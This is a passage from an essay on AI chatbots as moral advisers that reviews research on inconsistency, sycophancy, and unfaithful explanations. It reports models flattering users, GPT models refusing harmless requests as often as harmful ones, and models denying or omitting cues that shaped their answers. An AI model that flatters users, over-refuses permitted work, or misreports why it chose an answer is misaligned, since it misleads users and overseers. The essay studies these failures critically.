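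| Model | Lever: "Should I?" | Lever: "permissible?" | Bridge: "Should I?" | Bridge: "permissible?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14% | 99% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 100% | 7% | 92% |
| o3-mini | 100% | 100% | 2% | 53% |
| o3 | 86% | 97% | 5% | 9% |

GPT-4o refused or said nothing definite in 69% of its answers, so its 14% figure doesn't show that it opposed pulling the lever. Himmelreich thinks that "Should I?" triggers the model's safety training because it sounds like a request for personal advice. But the phrase can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4o said yes every time when he described the dilemma in full and still asked "Should I pull the lever?"

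The two questions also differ in meaning. An act can be permissible without being what someone should do, so a person could consistently answer yes to one and no to the other. This difference might make sense of GPT-4o-mini's answers about the bridge, but its answers about the lever suggest otherwise, because it kept answering "Yes" to those even when Himmelreich reversed the meanings of "Yes" and "No".

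Himmelreich also found a change he had not looked for. On 5 March 2026, GPT-4o answered yes to the original lever question 30.3% of the time. Nine days later, the same version of the model, with the same prompt and settings, answered yes 14% of the time. The difference is too large to attribute to chance. He suspects that OpenAI changed the safety filters outside the model. If so, a chatbot's moral advice can change even when no new model is announced, and results from a March test may not apply to the system the daughter consults in April.

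Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large Language Models Show Amplified Cognitive Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, compared models with people and found a stronger omission bias in the models. Omission bias is a tendency to prefer harm from doing nothing over harm from acting. In the daughter's case, this would favour leaving her father where he is. Some philosophers think that causing harm is worse than allowing it, so a preference for inaction isn't always a mistake.

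The study also found that the models' decisions could flip depending on which option counted as "yes", and nobody can defend that inconsistency in this way. A chatbot that leaned towards "no" would tell the daughter not to move her father if she asked whether to move him, and not to leave him at home if she asked whether to leave him there.

### Yielding to pressure

A good adviser should change their mind when someone gives them a reason to, and otherwise hold firm. Kim and Flanigan (2026), in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, tested whether nine models can do both: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, four sizes of Llama 3, Mistral-24B and two sizes of Qwen3. Each model answered 1,000 factual and 2,000 moral questions, all with two options. It then answered again after reading, with no further argument, that experts or most people favoured one of the options.

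The researchers calculated two rates. The harmful rate is the share of right answers that a model abandoned when the message favoured the wrong option. The helpful rate is the share of wrong answers that it corrected when the message favoured the right one. They then divided one by the other:

compliance asymmetry: A = helpful rate / harmful rate

If A is well above 1, the model yields mostly when yielding improves its answer. If A is 1, it yields equally often whether yielding improves its answer or makes it worse. On factual questions, GPT-4o had a helpful rate of 20.9% and a harmful rate of 6.4%, so its A was about 3.3. On moral questions, the rates were 15.3% and 13.1%, so its A was only 1.17. Across the nine models, A averaged 1.58 for factual questions and 1.04 for moral ones.

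Kim and Flanigan conclude that the models follow moral pressure regardless of its direction. However, "right" here means matching the label in a set of test questions called ETHICS, and before any pressure the models matched these labels only 50.3% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. If their first answers matched the labels only by chance, we would expect pressure to change "right" answers about as easily as "wrong" ones, and A to be close to 1. Such a low score from models as capable as GPT-4o may also point to a problem with the labels or with the conversion to a two-option format.

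How often models yield to pressure is informative, even if the direction in which they yield is not. Under strong pressure, GPT-4o-mini abandoned 68.2% of its correct moral answers. Asking models to reason before answering made many of them less steady, and GPT-4o's harmful rate rose from 13.1% to 34.1%. Telling models to judge independently cut the average harmful rate from 37.1% to 16.3%, but the helpful rate fell almost as much, from 36.8% to 17.2%.

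Yielding to experts isn't always a fault, and Enoch would say that a person should sometimes do so. But the daughter's brother could type "every doctor I know says he should be in a home" without having asked any, and the chatbot couldn't check.

### Telling people they are wrong

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, March 2026) compared how often AI models and humans approve of what a user has done. The 11 models tested, including systems from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did.

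The team then tested the effects of this approval in experiments with more than 2,400 people. People who received sycophantic answers about a conflict became more convinced that they had been right and less willing to apologise or repair the relationship. They also trusted the sycophantic models more and preferred them. This is a serious problem for anyone who judges advice by its ratings, because an adviser can get higher ratings by leaving out what the person most needs to hear.

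Other evidence suggests that a model's candour depends on how people ask. In van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study, the models blamed only the narrator in 38.2% of cases when they had to choose from a list of verdicts. This fell to 9.2% when they received only the post and could reply freely, although people post on this forum to find out whether they were wrong. The models gave no verdict in about a fifth of their free replies. Changing the way of asking changed the verdict on the narrator from blamed to cleared 1,715 times, and from cleared to blamed only 395 times.

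Some of this may be tact. A reply such as "you could tell her you're sorry you raised your voice" contains a criticism without stating that the person was at fault. A language model sorted the free replies into verdicts, and when two people sorted 100 of them by hand, they agreed 88.7% of the time on whether a reply held the narrator partly or wholly responsible. The fall from 38.2% to 9.2% probably exaggerates the loss of candour, but it is so large that tact is unlikely to explain all of it.

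IBM Think's *The AI ethics illusion* describes an Anthropic study of more than 300,000 conversations about subjective matters between users and its chatbot Claude. Claude usually supported the user's values and often used the same language about them. It strongly resisted the user in about 3% of conversations, typically when a request broke Anthropic's rules. These figures don't measure how sycophantic Claude is, because many of the other users may have had good values. But they suggest that Claude strongly disagreed mostly with forbidden requests, and much less often with ordinary users who were treating someone badly.

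An adviser can also disapprove too readily. Suppose the care home bans visits for a new resident's first month, for no good reason, and the daughter asks a chatbot how to get round the rule. Lazar and two colleagues tested requests like this, in which the rule was unjust, illegitimate or absurd and helping would harm nobody. They mixed in requests that a model should refuse. OpenAI's GPT models refused both kinds at nearly the same high rate. xAI's Grok was just as poor at telling them apart, but it erred by helping with many of the harmful requests. Claude and Gemini distinguished them better. Making chatbots more critical would therefore not by itself make them better advisers.

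### Testing moral competence

An adviser could do well on all three measures by imitating good advice. *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (Haas, Bridgers and colleagues, 2026), a proposal from Google DeepMind and several universities, therefore distinguishes moral performance from moral competence. It defines performance as producing morally appropriate outputs, and competence as producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. The University of Alabama at Birmingham, where one of the authors works, gives the allocation of organ transplants as an example of a decision for which evidence of competence would be critical.

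Suppose a chatbot advises the daughter to let her father stay at home. If the advice is good, the chatbot has performed well, but it is competent only if it gave the advice because of something relevant, such as his understanding of the risk. To test this, a researcher could add to her message only that he has dementia. The advice should then change, or the chatbot should at least ask how much he still understands. If the researcher instead changes the family's city from Leeds to Bristol, the advice should stay the same. Haas and colleagues call for adversarial tests, which are designed to make a model fail, alongside tests for positive evidence of competence. They also want the tests to allow for moral pluralism, since people around the world use these systems and disagree about morality.

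Few existing tests come close to this. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar (2026), in *Beyond Verdicts*, a paper for the AI conference AAAI, surveyed 69 papers that evaluate the ethics of language models. About 75% compared the models' judgments with a reference answer, often the opinions of paid online workers. The survey argues that this is the wrong target for most moral problems, because reasonable people disagree about them. It proposes to ask instead whether a model behaves like a reasonable person, who:

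- reaches verdicts within an acceptable range
- can justify them with adequate reasons
- treats morally similar cases alike
- makes understandable mistakes when they do go wrong

Only 41% of the papers tested consistency, and none checked whether a model's justifications were the real basis of its verdicts. Nearly all the papers used short descriptions that contained little except the morally relevant facts. Snoswell and colleagues compare this to doing 99% of the work for the model and testing it on the last 1%. The daughter has to pick out the relevant facts herself. If she doesn't mention that her brother lives ten minutes away, a good adviser would ask who else could help. Only three of the 69 papers tested whether models recognise that they need more information.

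Lazar nevertheless thinks the newest models probably reason about moral questions better than the median human. Some of his evidence comes from MoReBench, a set of 1,000 moral cases for which philosophers wrote detailed marking criteria. The best models scored 60–70% when they analysed the cases, but Lazar's group pointed out that no human had taken the same test, so nobody knew what a good score was. The group then had models write the criteria, as the philosophers had done, and the models scored as high as 89%. Scores on the original task also rose when the group removed ambiguities from the philosophers' criteria. Lazar concludes that moral competence on single written cases is "either solved or solvable".

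This shows that models can list the considerations an expert would list, but not that they weigh them well. A written case also comes with most of the relevant facts already picked out. Lazar accepts the point about written cases, and his group has begun testing models on video. His research has received funding from OpenAI, though he has criticized the GPT models' refusals.

Some critics reject the idea that language models reason about morality. Ignacio Cofone, a legal scholar at Oxford, told IBM Think that these systems only predict the most plausible continuation of a text. That accurately describes a model's output, but it doesn't settle whether the model reasons about morality, because predicting how a careful adviser would continue might require keeping track of the facts that matter to such an adviser. The dementia test would give some evidence about whether the model does this.

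Lazar thinks the main weakness is now coherence, meaning whether a model's judgments about different cases fit together. His group wrote 100 "ladders", each with seven versions of a statement that become steadily better or worse. A ladder might run from saving one life to saving a thousand. The group then had models choose between each version and an unrelated option. A coherent model should choose the statement more often as it improves. The best models scored between 70% and 80%, compared with 10% for GLM 4.5 Base, a model without the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Scores were higher for subjects close to what that later training covers. Lazar suspects that a model's apparent character may not extend far beyond those subjects, but his group has not yet tested this.

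His essay is also the most recent evidence here, and it mostly names model families rather than specific versions. The models in the other studies, such as GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, date from 2024 and early 2025, and their developers have since released more capable ones. More capable models may not be more consistent. Reasoning models gave more consistent answers than GPT-4o about the lever, but not about the bridge, and in the study by Kim and Flanigan, models with more factual knowledge were no better at resisting misleading moral pressure.

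## Are the reasons an adviser states the reasons behind the advice?

Even good and consistent advice can come with reasons that played no part in producing it, because a good argument for a verdict may not describe how the adviser reached it. Suppose the chatbot advises the daughter to let her father stay at home because, it says, he understands the risk. That argument may be sound even if the chatbot would have recommended whatever she seemed to want. A true account of how an adviser reached a verdict can also be a poor argument for it. If the daughter's friend says "I told you to move him because I couldn't bear to watch you go through what I did," she is honest about where her advice came from but gives the daughter little reason to follow it.

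Often the adviser's argument is enough to judge the advice by, even if it isn't the real reason for the advice. The daughter can find out whether her father understands the risk, and if he does, that counts in favour of leaving him at home, whoever pointed it out. She needs a true account of the adviser's reasons when she can't check the argument herself, or when she wants to know how the adviser will judge the next case. A hospital that discovers its system ranks patients partly by postcode should stop using it, even if every written rationale looks sensible.

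It is harder to tell whether an adviser's stated reasons are the real ones when a moral question is hard, because there are respectable arguments on both sides. An adviser who chose an answer for a bad reason can nearly always find a good one to give. So a sound argument for keeping the father at home doesn't show that the adviser compared it with the argument for moving him.

### Reasons that come after the judgement

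The psychologist Jonathan Haidt argued in *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* (2001) that people usually reach moral judgements before they reason about them. On his account, a person hears about an act and feels at once that it is wrong. She looks for reasons afterwards, mostly because someone asks for them, and looks for ones that support her judgement, as a lawyer does for a client. Psychologists call this post hoc reasoning. Haidt thought it could still be useful, because one person's argument can change how another person feels about a case. He accepted that people sometimes reason their way to a view that contradicts their first reaction, but thought this was rare. If he is right, the priest probably felt that the father should stay where he is and found his reasons when the daughter asked for them, though they could still help her.

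Haidt drew on older evidence that people are poor at explaining their own choices. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, recounts an experiment in which Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked people to choose among four identical pairs of stockings. They chose the far-right pair almost four times as often as the far-left pair. None mentioned its position, and they explained their choices by citing nonexistent differences between the stockings.

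For moral judgements, the best-known evidence is moral dumbfounding, which means keeping a moral judgement while being unable to give a reason for it. In 2000, Haidt, Fredrik Björklund and Scott Murphy interviewed thirty students at the University of Virginia about several odd stories. In one, a brother and sister, Mark and Julie, sleep together once on holiday. They use two kinds of contraception, enjoy it, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. Only 20% of the students thought this was acceptable. When the others mentioned birth defects or emotional damage, the interviewer reminded them that the story ruled these out. Many then gave up their reasons but kept their verdict, saying they couldn't explain it and just knew it was wrong.

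Critics reply that the students had good reasons, which the interviewer talked them out of. The philosopher Peter Railton offers a parallel story in which siblings play Russian roulette, enjoy it and come away unhurt. What they did was still wrong because they took a terrible risk, and nobody would be puzzled that people disapprove. Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The Curious Tale of Julie and Mark*, found that participants tended not to believe that the incest between Julie and Mark was harmless. Once the researchers took into account these doubts and participants' view that incest breaks a rule worth keeping, hardly any dumbfounding remained.

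The dispute continued in 2017, when Cillian McHugh and colleagues again found dumbfounded participants, both in interviews and on a computer. In 2020 they reported that many people who appeared to rely on a principle about harm couldn't state it or didn't apply it consistently, which cast doubt on whether the principle explained their judgement. Dumbfounding probably happens, but less often than the first interviews suggested. It also shows only that people sometimes can't state a reason. An experienced nurse might well be right about what a dying patient is owed and still look dumbfounded because she can't put it into words.

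### Defending a view one never held

Other research shows more directly that people can give sincere reasons that had nothing to do with their answer. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg (2012) gave 160 people in Sweden a survey on a clipboard that asked how far they agreed with 12 statements, about either general moral principles or issues in the news. One statement was that governments should be forbidden to monitor email and internet traffic on a large scale to fight crime and terrorism.

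The researchers had lightly glued a strip of statements over the first page. When participants turned the page, the strip stuck to the back of the clipboard and exposed another set underneath. Two of these meant the opposite of the originals, for example with "permitted" in place of "forbidden", but the participants' ratings were unchanged. The researchers then asked participants to read three statements aloud, including the two reversed ones, and to explain their ratings.

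Sixty-nine percent of the participants accepted at least one of the two reversals as their own view, and 53 percent argued clearly for the opposite of what they had originally marked on at least one of them. This failure to notice a switched answer is called choice blindness.

The trick may have caught some people who had no firm opinion, and others may have noticed a mistake but felt too awkward to mention it. The experiment also doesn't show that people invent their reasons when nobody has switched their answers. But someone listening to a participant defend government surveillance could not have told that he had opposed it a few minutes earlier. Sincerity and fluency are therefore poor evidence that a stated reason produced the judgement.

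Wu found an even stronger effect when people had no previous stake in the question. Fifty participants chose the better of two AI-written answers and then justified their choice. On four occasions, the screen showed them the answer they had rejected when they had to justify their choice. They failed to report 91% of these swaps. Some of their justifications described the answer they had actually chosen, so part of the original reason had survived even though they hadn't noticed the swap. Others praised features found only in the answer they had rejected.

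### Testing whether a model's explanation is faithful

Researchers can't hide a strip of paper inside a language model, but they can change its prompt. The standard test of a faithful explanation works like this:

1. Ask the model a set of questions and record its answers.
2. Ask them again with a cue that favours a particular answer, such as "a professor I know thinks the answer is A".
3. Find the answers that changed in the direction of the cue.
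4. Count how many of the explanations for those answers mention the cue as a reason.

Suppose that in a hypothetical test, 40 answers change when a cue is added, and 10 of the 40 explanations mention the cue's influence. Then 25% of the explanations are faithful in this respect. The other 30 may give good reasons, but they leave out the cue's influence. Some answers change by chance, so researchers should also repeat the questions without a cue. If 5 of the 40 changes would have happened anyway, the better estimate is 10/35, or about 29%.

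The stockings experiment used the same logic, with position as the cue, and none of the explanations were faithful. The test is better at detecting unfaithful explanations than at confirming faithful ones. A model's explanation could include the effect of the professor's opinion but omit the effect of a patient's postcode, which nobody thought to vary.

In *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026) applied a version of this test to the moral choices of models from five families, including GPT-5.2, DeepSeek V3.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast. In the main task, a model had to choose which of two groups to save from death, for example five young people or six old ones. The researchers then added a cue favoring one group, such as "I personally would prefer to save" the young, and in separate runs added the matching cue for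 the other group. They did the same with questions from BBQ, which tests for social stereotypes, and DailyDilemmas, which covers everyday moral conflicts.

| Task | Average shift after a cue | Average drift when nothing changed | Significant effects that went against the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom to save | 15.0 points | 1.1 points | 17.7% |
| BBQ | 17.7 points | 1.7 points | 10.5% |
| DailyDilemmas | 12.3 points | 2.5 points | 0.2% |

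The last column shows how often a cue shifted choices in the opposite direction. For example, DeepSeek normally saved six old people over five young ones, but when a cue in the prompt favoured the old, it saved the young in six of eight runs. In such cases, models that wrote out their reasoning often mentioned fairness or discrimination, as if they were correcting for an improper request.

After some of the choices, the researchers asked the model whether anything in the prompt had tried to influence it and whether this had worked. In 78% of the trials where a cue had significantly backfired, the model correctly named the cue but said it had not affected the choice. Most of these trials came from GPT-5.2. Cues backfired much less often with DeepSeek, and in the few cases on the life-saving task, 92% of its replies said that the cue had pushed the choice the other way.

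This is the most direct evidence on moral questions, but the 78% is an upper limit on false denials, because some of the denials may have been true. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model saves the young in 50 of 100 runs without a cue and in 65 after a cue that favours the old. The cue then changed the decision in about 15 of the 65 runs. In the other 50, the model would have saved the young anyway, so a reply that the cue had no effect could be true. A hospital still couldn't rely on such a reply, since it wouldn't show whether the cue had changed the decision in that run.

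### Lofty reasons and invented ones

A mismatch between reasons and choices can also appear without any added cue. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models six classic dilemmas, including one in which a man named Heinz can save his dying wife only by stealing a drug. Another model sorted more than 600 answers into psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development, which run from avoiding punishment, through respect for rules and social order, to universal principles.

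Eighty-six percent of the answers fell into the top two stages, compared with about 20% of human reasoning. The level hardly varied between dilemmas or between small and large models. Kasat and colleagues call this moral ventriloquism, because they think training has taught the models to sound like mature moral thinkers whatever the dilemma. Some models, including GPT-OSS-120B and Llama 4 Scout, also gave high-stage justifications for choices that the researchers classed at a lower stage. The largest reasoning models showed this mismatch least.

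The uniform tone is a good reason not to be impressed when a chatbot's answer mentions human dignity. It is weaker evidence that the stated reasons are not the real ones, since a person might also defend every decision in the same elevated style and mean it. The finding about mismatched choices depends on assigning each choice a stage, which is questionable because Kohlberg scored people's reasoning, and someone at any stage can reach either decision in the Heinz dilemma. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026), a study of healthcare allocation, cites research in which models' stated moral positions differ from their decisions. A hospital that asks a system for its principles may therefore learn little about how the system will rank patients.

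Results on other kinds of questions also suggest that models often leave out what influenced their answers. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions and read the reasoning that models wrote before answering. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's 39%. Both models date from early 2025, so the rates may be different for current ones.

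A simpler experiment shows how a model can produce a reason after the choice. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) describes a game in which a model read ten numbered options and an instruction to choose one secretly. The model had not made a choice at that point, because every run had exactly the same text and therefore the same internal state. When it later had to name its choice, its answers were spread across the ten options, and its explanations supported whichever option it had named. But when the researchers had put both a choice and a reason for it into the text beforehand, the model reported that reason. Models can therefore report a reason that is already in the text, but they will also produce one when there is none.

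Wu also tried the choice-swapping trick on 15 models, by calmly telling each one that it had preferred the answer it had rejected. Nine models accepted this at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six between 4.1% and 33.0%. The models did much better than the human participants, but the comparison is unfair because the models' earlier answers were still in the conversation. DeepSeek R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7% when its earlier reasons were missing. In *Beyond Sycophancy*, Wang and Koch (2026) had eight models judge 78 moral dilemmas. A made-up position influenced the models more when the prompt presented it as their own earlier answer. If the brother told a chatbot that it had recommended the care home last week, it might lean that way and then supply reasons.

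Users may find it hard to detect an unfaithful explanation themselves, because it need not contradict anything. It may just leave something out.

### Looking inside the model

Researchers can also study the numbers inside a model as it works. A common tool is the probe, a simple program trained to predict from those numbers whether a text involves, say, harm or unfairness. If the probe succeeds, the model's internal state contains that information. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) used six probes, for care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity. The six categories were distinct but related, so the models had more than a single detector for moral content. For dilemmas, the internal state seemed to represent the conflict between values, not a verdict already reached.

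*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews earlier studies with similar findings, but also evidence that these representations can be brittle and biased. In some of that research, models changed their justifications depending on who seemed to be asking.

A probe can show that a model contains information but not that the model used it. Similarly, every member of a hospital committee may know where a patient lives, but this doesn't prove that any of them based their vote on it. To find out whether a model used the information, researchers have to change its internal state and see whether the answer changes too. Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic did this in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, one part of the calculation estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out its last digit. When asked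 how it got 95, the model described the method taught in schools, adding the units and carrying the one, which gives the right answer but wasn't the method it had used.

The researchers got a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and adding two numbers is far simpler than weighing an old man's wishes against his safety. For now, these methods can expose some false explanations of short answers, but they can't show why a model gave a page of moral advice.

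### Is there a double standard?

If people also invent reasons after the fact, it may seem unfair to demand more of machines. The philosopher John Zerilli and colleagues made this argument in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019). They note that nobody can inspect the workings of a judge's brain, and that judges' own accounts of their decisions are unreliable. Society still accepts human decisions if the stated reasons are good enough, and courts even convict people based on motives they have to infer from the evidence. Zerilli and colleagues conclude that a machine should have to give the kind of reasons people give each other, and that requiring an account of its inner workings asks too much.

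This is not an argument for doing without reasons. *Should we be concerned that the decisions of AIs are inscrutable?* (Zerilli, 2021) contrasts a pocket calculator, which is so dependable that nobody needs its reasons, with a tool that predicts whether a prisoner will reoffend. Many questions in law and ethics have no single correct answer, and Zerilli thinks that knowing a system works properly on such questions just means being satisfied with its reasons. It is disputed whether a good enough record could make up for missing reasons. Even on Zerilli's view, someone satisfied with the written reasons might withdraw their approval on learning that a postcode had produced the ranking.

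Defenders of a stricter standard for machines point to several differences between human and AI advisers, including that people can question a human adviser over time. The priest remembers what he told the daughter in January, and she can ask why he says something else in March. If he said his principle was respect for her father's wishes, she can see whether he applies it to other families. A chatbot may have no record of the earlier conversation, and its developer may have altered it since, as seems to have happened in Himmelreich's tests. But models are easier to question in another way. A researcher can put the same case to a model a hundred times and change only the patient's postcode. This wouldn't work with a priest, because he would remember the earlier versions. With the right access, a hospital could learn more about hidden influences on its AI system than about those on its senior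 consultant.

Human advisers also share their listeners' concepts and much of their experience. The daughter can guess at motives the priest hasn't mentioned, for example that he is wary of care homes because his own mother was unhappy in one. Such guesses are less reliable with a language model. In *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (2026), five models judged whistleblowers much as people did but attributed different motives to them. A user who saw only the matching verdicts could easily assume that the thinking behind them matched too. People also misread each other, especially across cultures, so the advantage of human advisers is a matter of degree.

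The prospect of consequences is a better reason to trust an adviser's effort than to trust his explanations. The priest may lose the family's trust if he gives careless advice, and he will have to face the father at church. That gives him a reason to think harder, but it doesn't necessarily make him more candid, because someone who fears blame may offer the most defensible reason instead of the real one.

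The strongest difference between human and AI advisers is scale. If a chatbot gave nine million moral answers a week and a hidden quirk spoiled one in a hundred, 90,000 people would get bad advice every week, all with the same slant. Many priests also give bad advice, but their prejudices differ, and a parishioner who asks two of them may notice that they disagree. Two friends who ask the same chatbot may take its repeated error for confirmation. A developer can correct the model for everybody at once, but only if someone has found the error, which the model's written reasons may not reveal.

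The double-standard argument is right that complete insight into an adviser's mind is too much to ask of anyone, but that doesn't mean machines should be excused for everything people are excused for. The evidence about stockings, surveys and clipboards is an equally good reason to trust people's explanations less, particularly when those people are deciding what happens to others. And when an AI system advises millions of people, it is reasonable to expect its developers to run tests that no one could run on a human adviser such as a priest.

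### Opacity and authority

Webb Keane, an anthropologist, and Ambuj Tewari, an AI researcher, argue in Fortune's *The GPT Oracle* (2026) that chatbots seem authoritative partly because nobody can follow how they reach their answers. They compare chatbots with oracles such as the Ram Shalaka, a Hindu practice in which a person with a question puts a finger on one of 225 squares and a fixed counting procedure leads to a verse of scripture. Nobody can explain how a random square connects with the person's problem. According to Keane and Tewari, this is part of the oracle's appeal, because an answer that no human chose seems to be disinterested and to come from beyond human limits.

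Keane and Tewari also mention Ask Delphi, a website from 2021 that gave moral verdicts and received three million questions in a few weeks. Its designers hadn't intended it as a moral authority but worried that users would treat it as one. According to a summary of Keane and Tewari's argument in Financiarul, a Romanian news site, publishing a model's internal numbers would not remove the mystery, because the amount of arithmetic makes any one answer hard to explain. Keane and Tewari don't claim that ChatGPT is a new Delphi or that most people think AI is divine.

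Cheng and colleagues also note that people describe AI as opaque and mysterious, yet all-knowing. But they point out that traditional oracles, unlike AI, gave ambiguous answers that people had to interpret. A chatbot gives the daughter a clear recommendation, usually with reasons, so she may not feel that anything is hidden from her.

The experiments on moral advice offer little support for the idea that mystery increases influence, since advice attributed to ChatGPT influenced participants no more than the same advice attributed to a person. But a person's reasoning is opaque too, and the experiments did not vary what participants knew about how the chatbot works. A direct test would explain to half of the participants how a language model produces text, then compare how much the same advice influences each group.

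## Can moral guidance be legitimate when nobody can understand its reasons?

Suppose the daughter gives up trying to find out why the chatbot told her to leave her father at home. Following the advice may still be reasonable. Nobody blames her for giving him the tablets his doctor prescribes without knowing how they work.

A person who doesn't know how a chatbot reached its moral verdict can still judge its argument for herself, so not knowing often matters little. Moral guidance is much harder to defend when nobody can find a convincing argument for the verdict.

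### The argument from reliability

The case for relying on such guidance has three premises:

1. People often rely, quite properly, on experts whose reasoning they can't follow.
2. This is proper because they have good evidence that the experts are reliable.
3. An AI adviser could be reliable about moral questions, and people could have good evidence that it is.

If all three are true, people could properly rely on an AI system's moral advice without understanding the reasons for it.

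Ross (2022), in *AI and the expert*, supports the first two premises. She compares machines with specialists, whereas Zerilli compares them with ordinary people. A doctor could fully explain her reasoning to a patient only by giving him much of her own training, and people leave their homes before a hurricane because a meteorologist tells them to. Following the philosopher John Hardwig, Ross considers such deference reasonable when laypeople have not done the reasoning themselves, cannot do it, and cannot assess the expert's evidence.

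She adapts these conditions to AI. An opaque system is a candidate for deference if neither people nor transparent systems have done the task on the same scale, no transparent system could do it, and nobody can explain the opaque one in the time available. People would still need a reason to trust it. They have reason to trust doctors because institutions license them and can revoke their licences, and because independently trained experts often agree. Ross argues that transparency matters mainly as a sign of trustworthiness, so other evidence of trustworthiness could replace it.

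She admits that institutions for certifying AI have no long record of success. As a speculative substitute, she suggests measuring an AI system's experience in epochs, which are complete passes through its training data. But going through the same data many times is not the same as handling many real cases.

Her comparison also has a limit that matters for moral advice. A patient can't follow a doctor's reasoning, but other doctors can, and they sit on the boards that license doctors. If nobody can follow an AI adviser's reasoning, no experts can assess it in this way. Ross doesn't extend her argument to moral advice, and she wants people to keep making the value judgements in each case.

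### Paracetamol and the organ queue

Some things work even though no expert fully understands them. *Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) gives the example of paracetamol, which people have trusted for decades while researchers are still working out how it relieves pain. Trials showed that it works, and people trust the institutions that approved it.

Understanding a system isn't enough for trust either. Babic and colleagues imagine a simple, transparent program that manages a queue for donated organs using fair criteria, except that it lowers the chances of anyone who drives a red sports car. People wouldn't trust this program, because they could see that it used that rule.

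Babic and colleagues conclude that people can trust a system they can't explain if it is reliable and justifiable. A system is justifiable, roughly, if there are good enough moral reasons for the way its use distributes benefits and harms. These don't have to be the reasons that produced its output. They compare this with an appeal court, which asks whether a trial judge's stated reasons are sound without trying to discover what actually motivated the judge. In their example of a result that would be hard to justify, a system ranks 100 patients for a kidney and puts 50 white patients, all in their fifties and in poor health, ahead of 50 black patients, all in their twenties and in good health. A patient ranked 57th could object without knowing anything about the program.

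Under this standard, a hospital can use a system whose workings nobody can follow, but it can act on the system's ranking only if somebody can defend that ranking with moral reasons. Babic and colleagues think a person should supply those reasons, at least for now, and doubt that machines can decide between competing values. So their argument supports opaque guidance only when people can find good reasons for it themselves.

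Paracetamol doesn't support more than this. People took it for decades without anyone being able to say why it worked, but they could report whether their headaches had gone. The third premise therefore depends on whether moral advice can pass a comparable test.

### Checking a moral adviser's record

Sarah McGrath argues that such guidance can't be legitimate, at least on controversial questions. Someone who knows nothing about meteorology can test a weather forecaster by writing down her forecasts and looking out of the window. This test, called calibration, works because he can observe the weather without asking the forecaster or relying on a theory of his own. But to test a moral adviser, he would have to compare its verdicts with his own moral judgements, which are what he wanted help with.

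In her podcast interview *Are there moral experts*, McGrath worries less about whether moral experts exist than about how to identify them. According to the Prindle Institute's *What Should You Do in the Face of Moral Disagreement?*, she infers that we should treat other people as our equals in moral judgement, because we have no independent way to pick out the better judges. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* makes the related argument that moral deference seems suspicious because it looks like deferring to someone no better placed than oneself. If this is right, proof that an adviser was better placed would remove much of the suspicion, but McGrath's point is that such proof is hard to get.

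Ben Sherman replies in *Moral Disagreement and Epistemic Advantages* that people can sometimes tell who is better placed to judge a moral question. He argues that supporters of marriage equality and gender equality can now reasonably think they are less likely than their opponents to be mistaken. Such a comparison is harder to make with a computer program, because it has no upbringing or social position that might have distorted its view in familiar ways.

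The philosopher Scott Robbins draws a stricter conclusion about machines, arguing that we shouldn't delegate evaluative judgements to them because nobody can check whether the output is correct. A surgeon can take a sample to check whether a program has correctly identified a tumour on a scan, but no such test can show whether it is right that one patient deserves a liver more than another.

Robbins also sees a problem with using machine learning for such decisions. To check that a system relies only on acceptable considerations, people must already know what those are, and then they don't need the system. Babic and colleagues answer that people may know which considerations count without knowing how much each should count. For example, a law school might admit students based on university grades and a test score, and use a program to find the best combination. This is a good answer for law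 schools, which can later see how their students do and fit the weights to those results. But a hospital deciding how much weight to give waiting time against years of life gained has no later result to fit the weights to.

### Two advisers with the same record

Howell suggested testing an adviser on questions one can judge and then trusting it on others, but this test can fail to distinguish an adviser that tracks what is right from one that tracks what people approve of. In an invented example, the daughter tests an AI adviser of each kind on 100 settled cases, such as whether someone may steal from a blind neighbour, and both agree with her every time.

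The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a result favours one explanation over another:

likelihood ratio = P(100 matches, if the adviser tracks what is right) / P(100 matches, if it tracks approval)

If people are right about all the settled cases, each adviser is certain to match on every one, so the ratio is 1/1 = 1. The daughter updates her opinion by multiplying her original odds by this ratio. If she began by thinking it four times as likely that a particular chatbot tracks approval, she should still think so after the test, even if it included another 900 settled cases.

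The record has some value because it rules out an adviser that answers yes or no at random, which would have almost no chance of matching 100 times. But it can't be used to tell the two advisers apart where the difference matters, on questions where what is right differs from what people approve of. The daughter's own question isn't settled, which is why she wants advice.

The result is worse if people are sometimes wrong about the settled cases. Suppose they are wrong about one in twenty, at random. The adviser that tracks what is right would then agree with them on any one case with probability 0.95, and on all 100 with probability 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.006. The adviser that tracks approval would still agree with them every time, so it would be about 170 times as likely to produce a perfect record.

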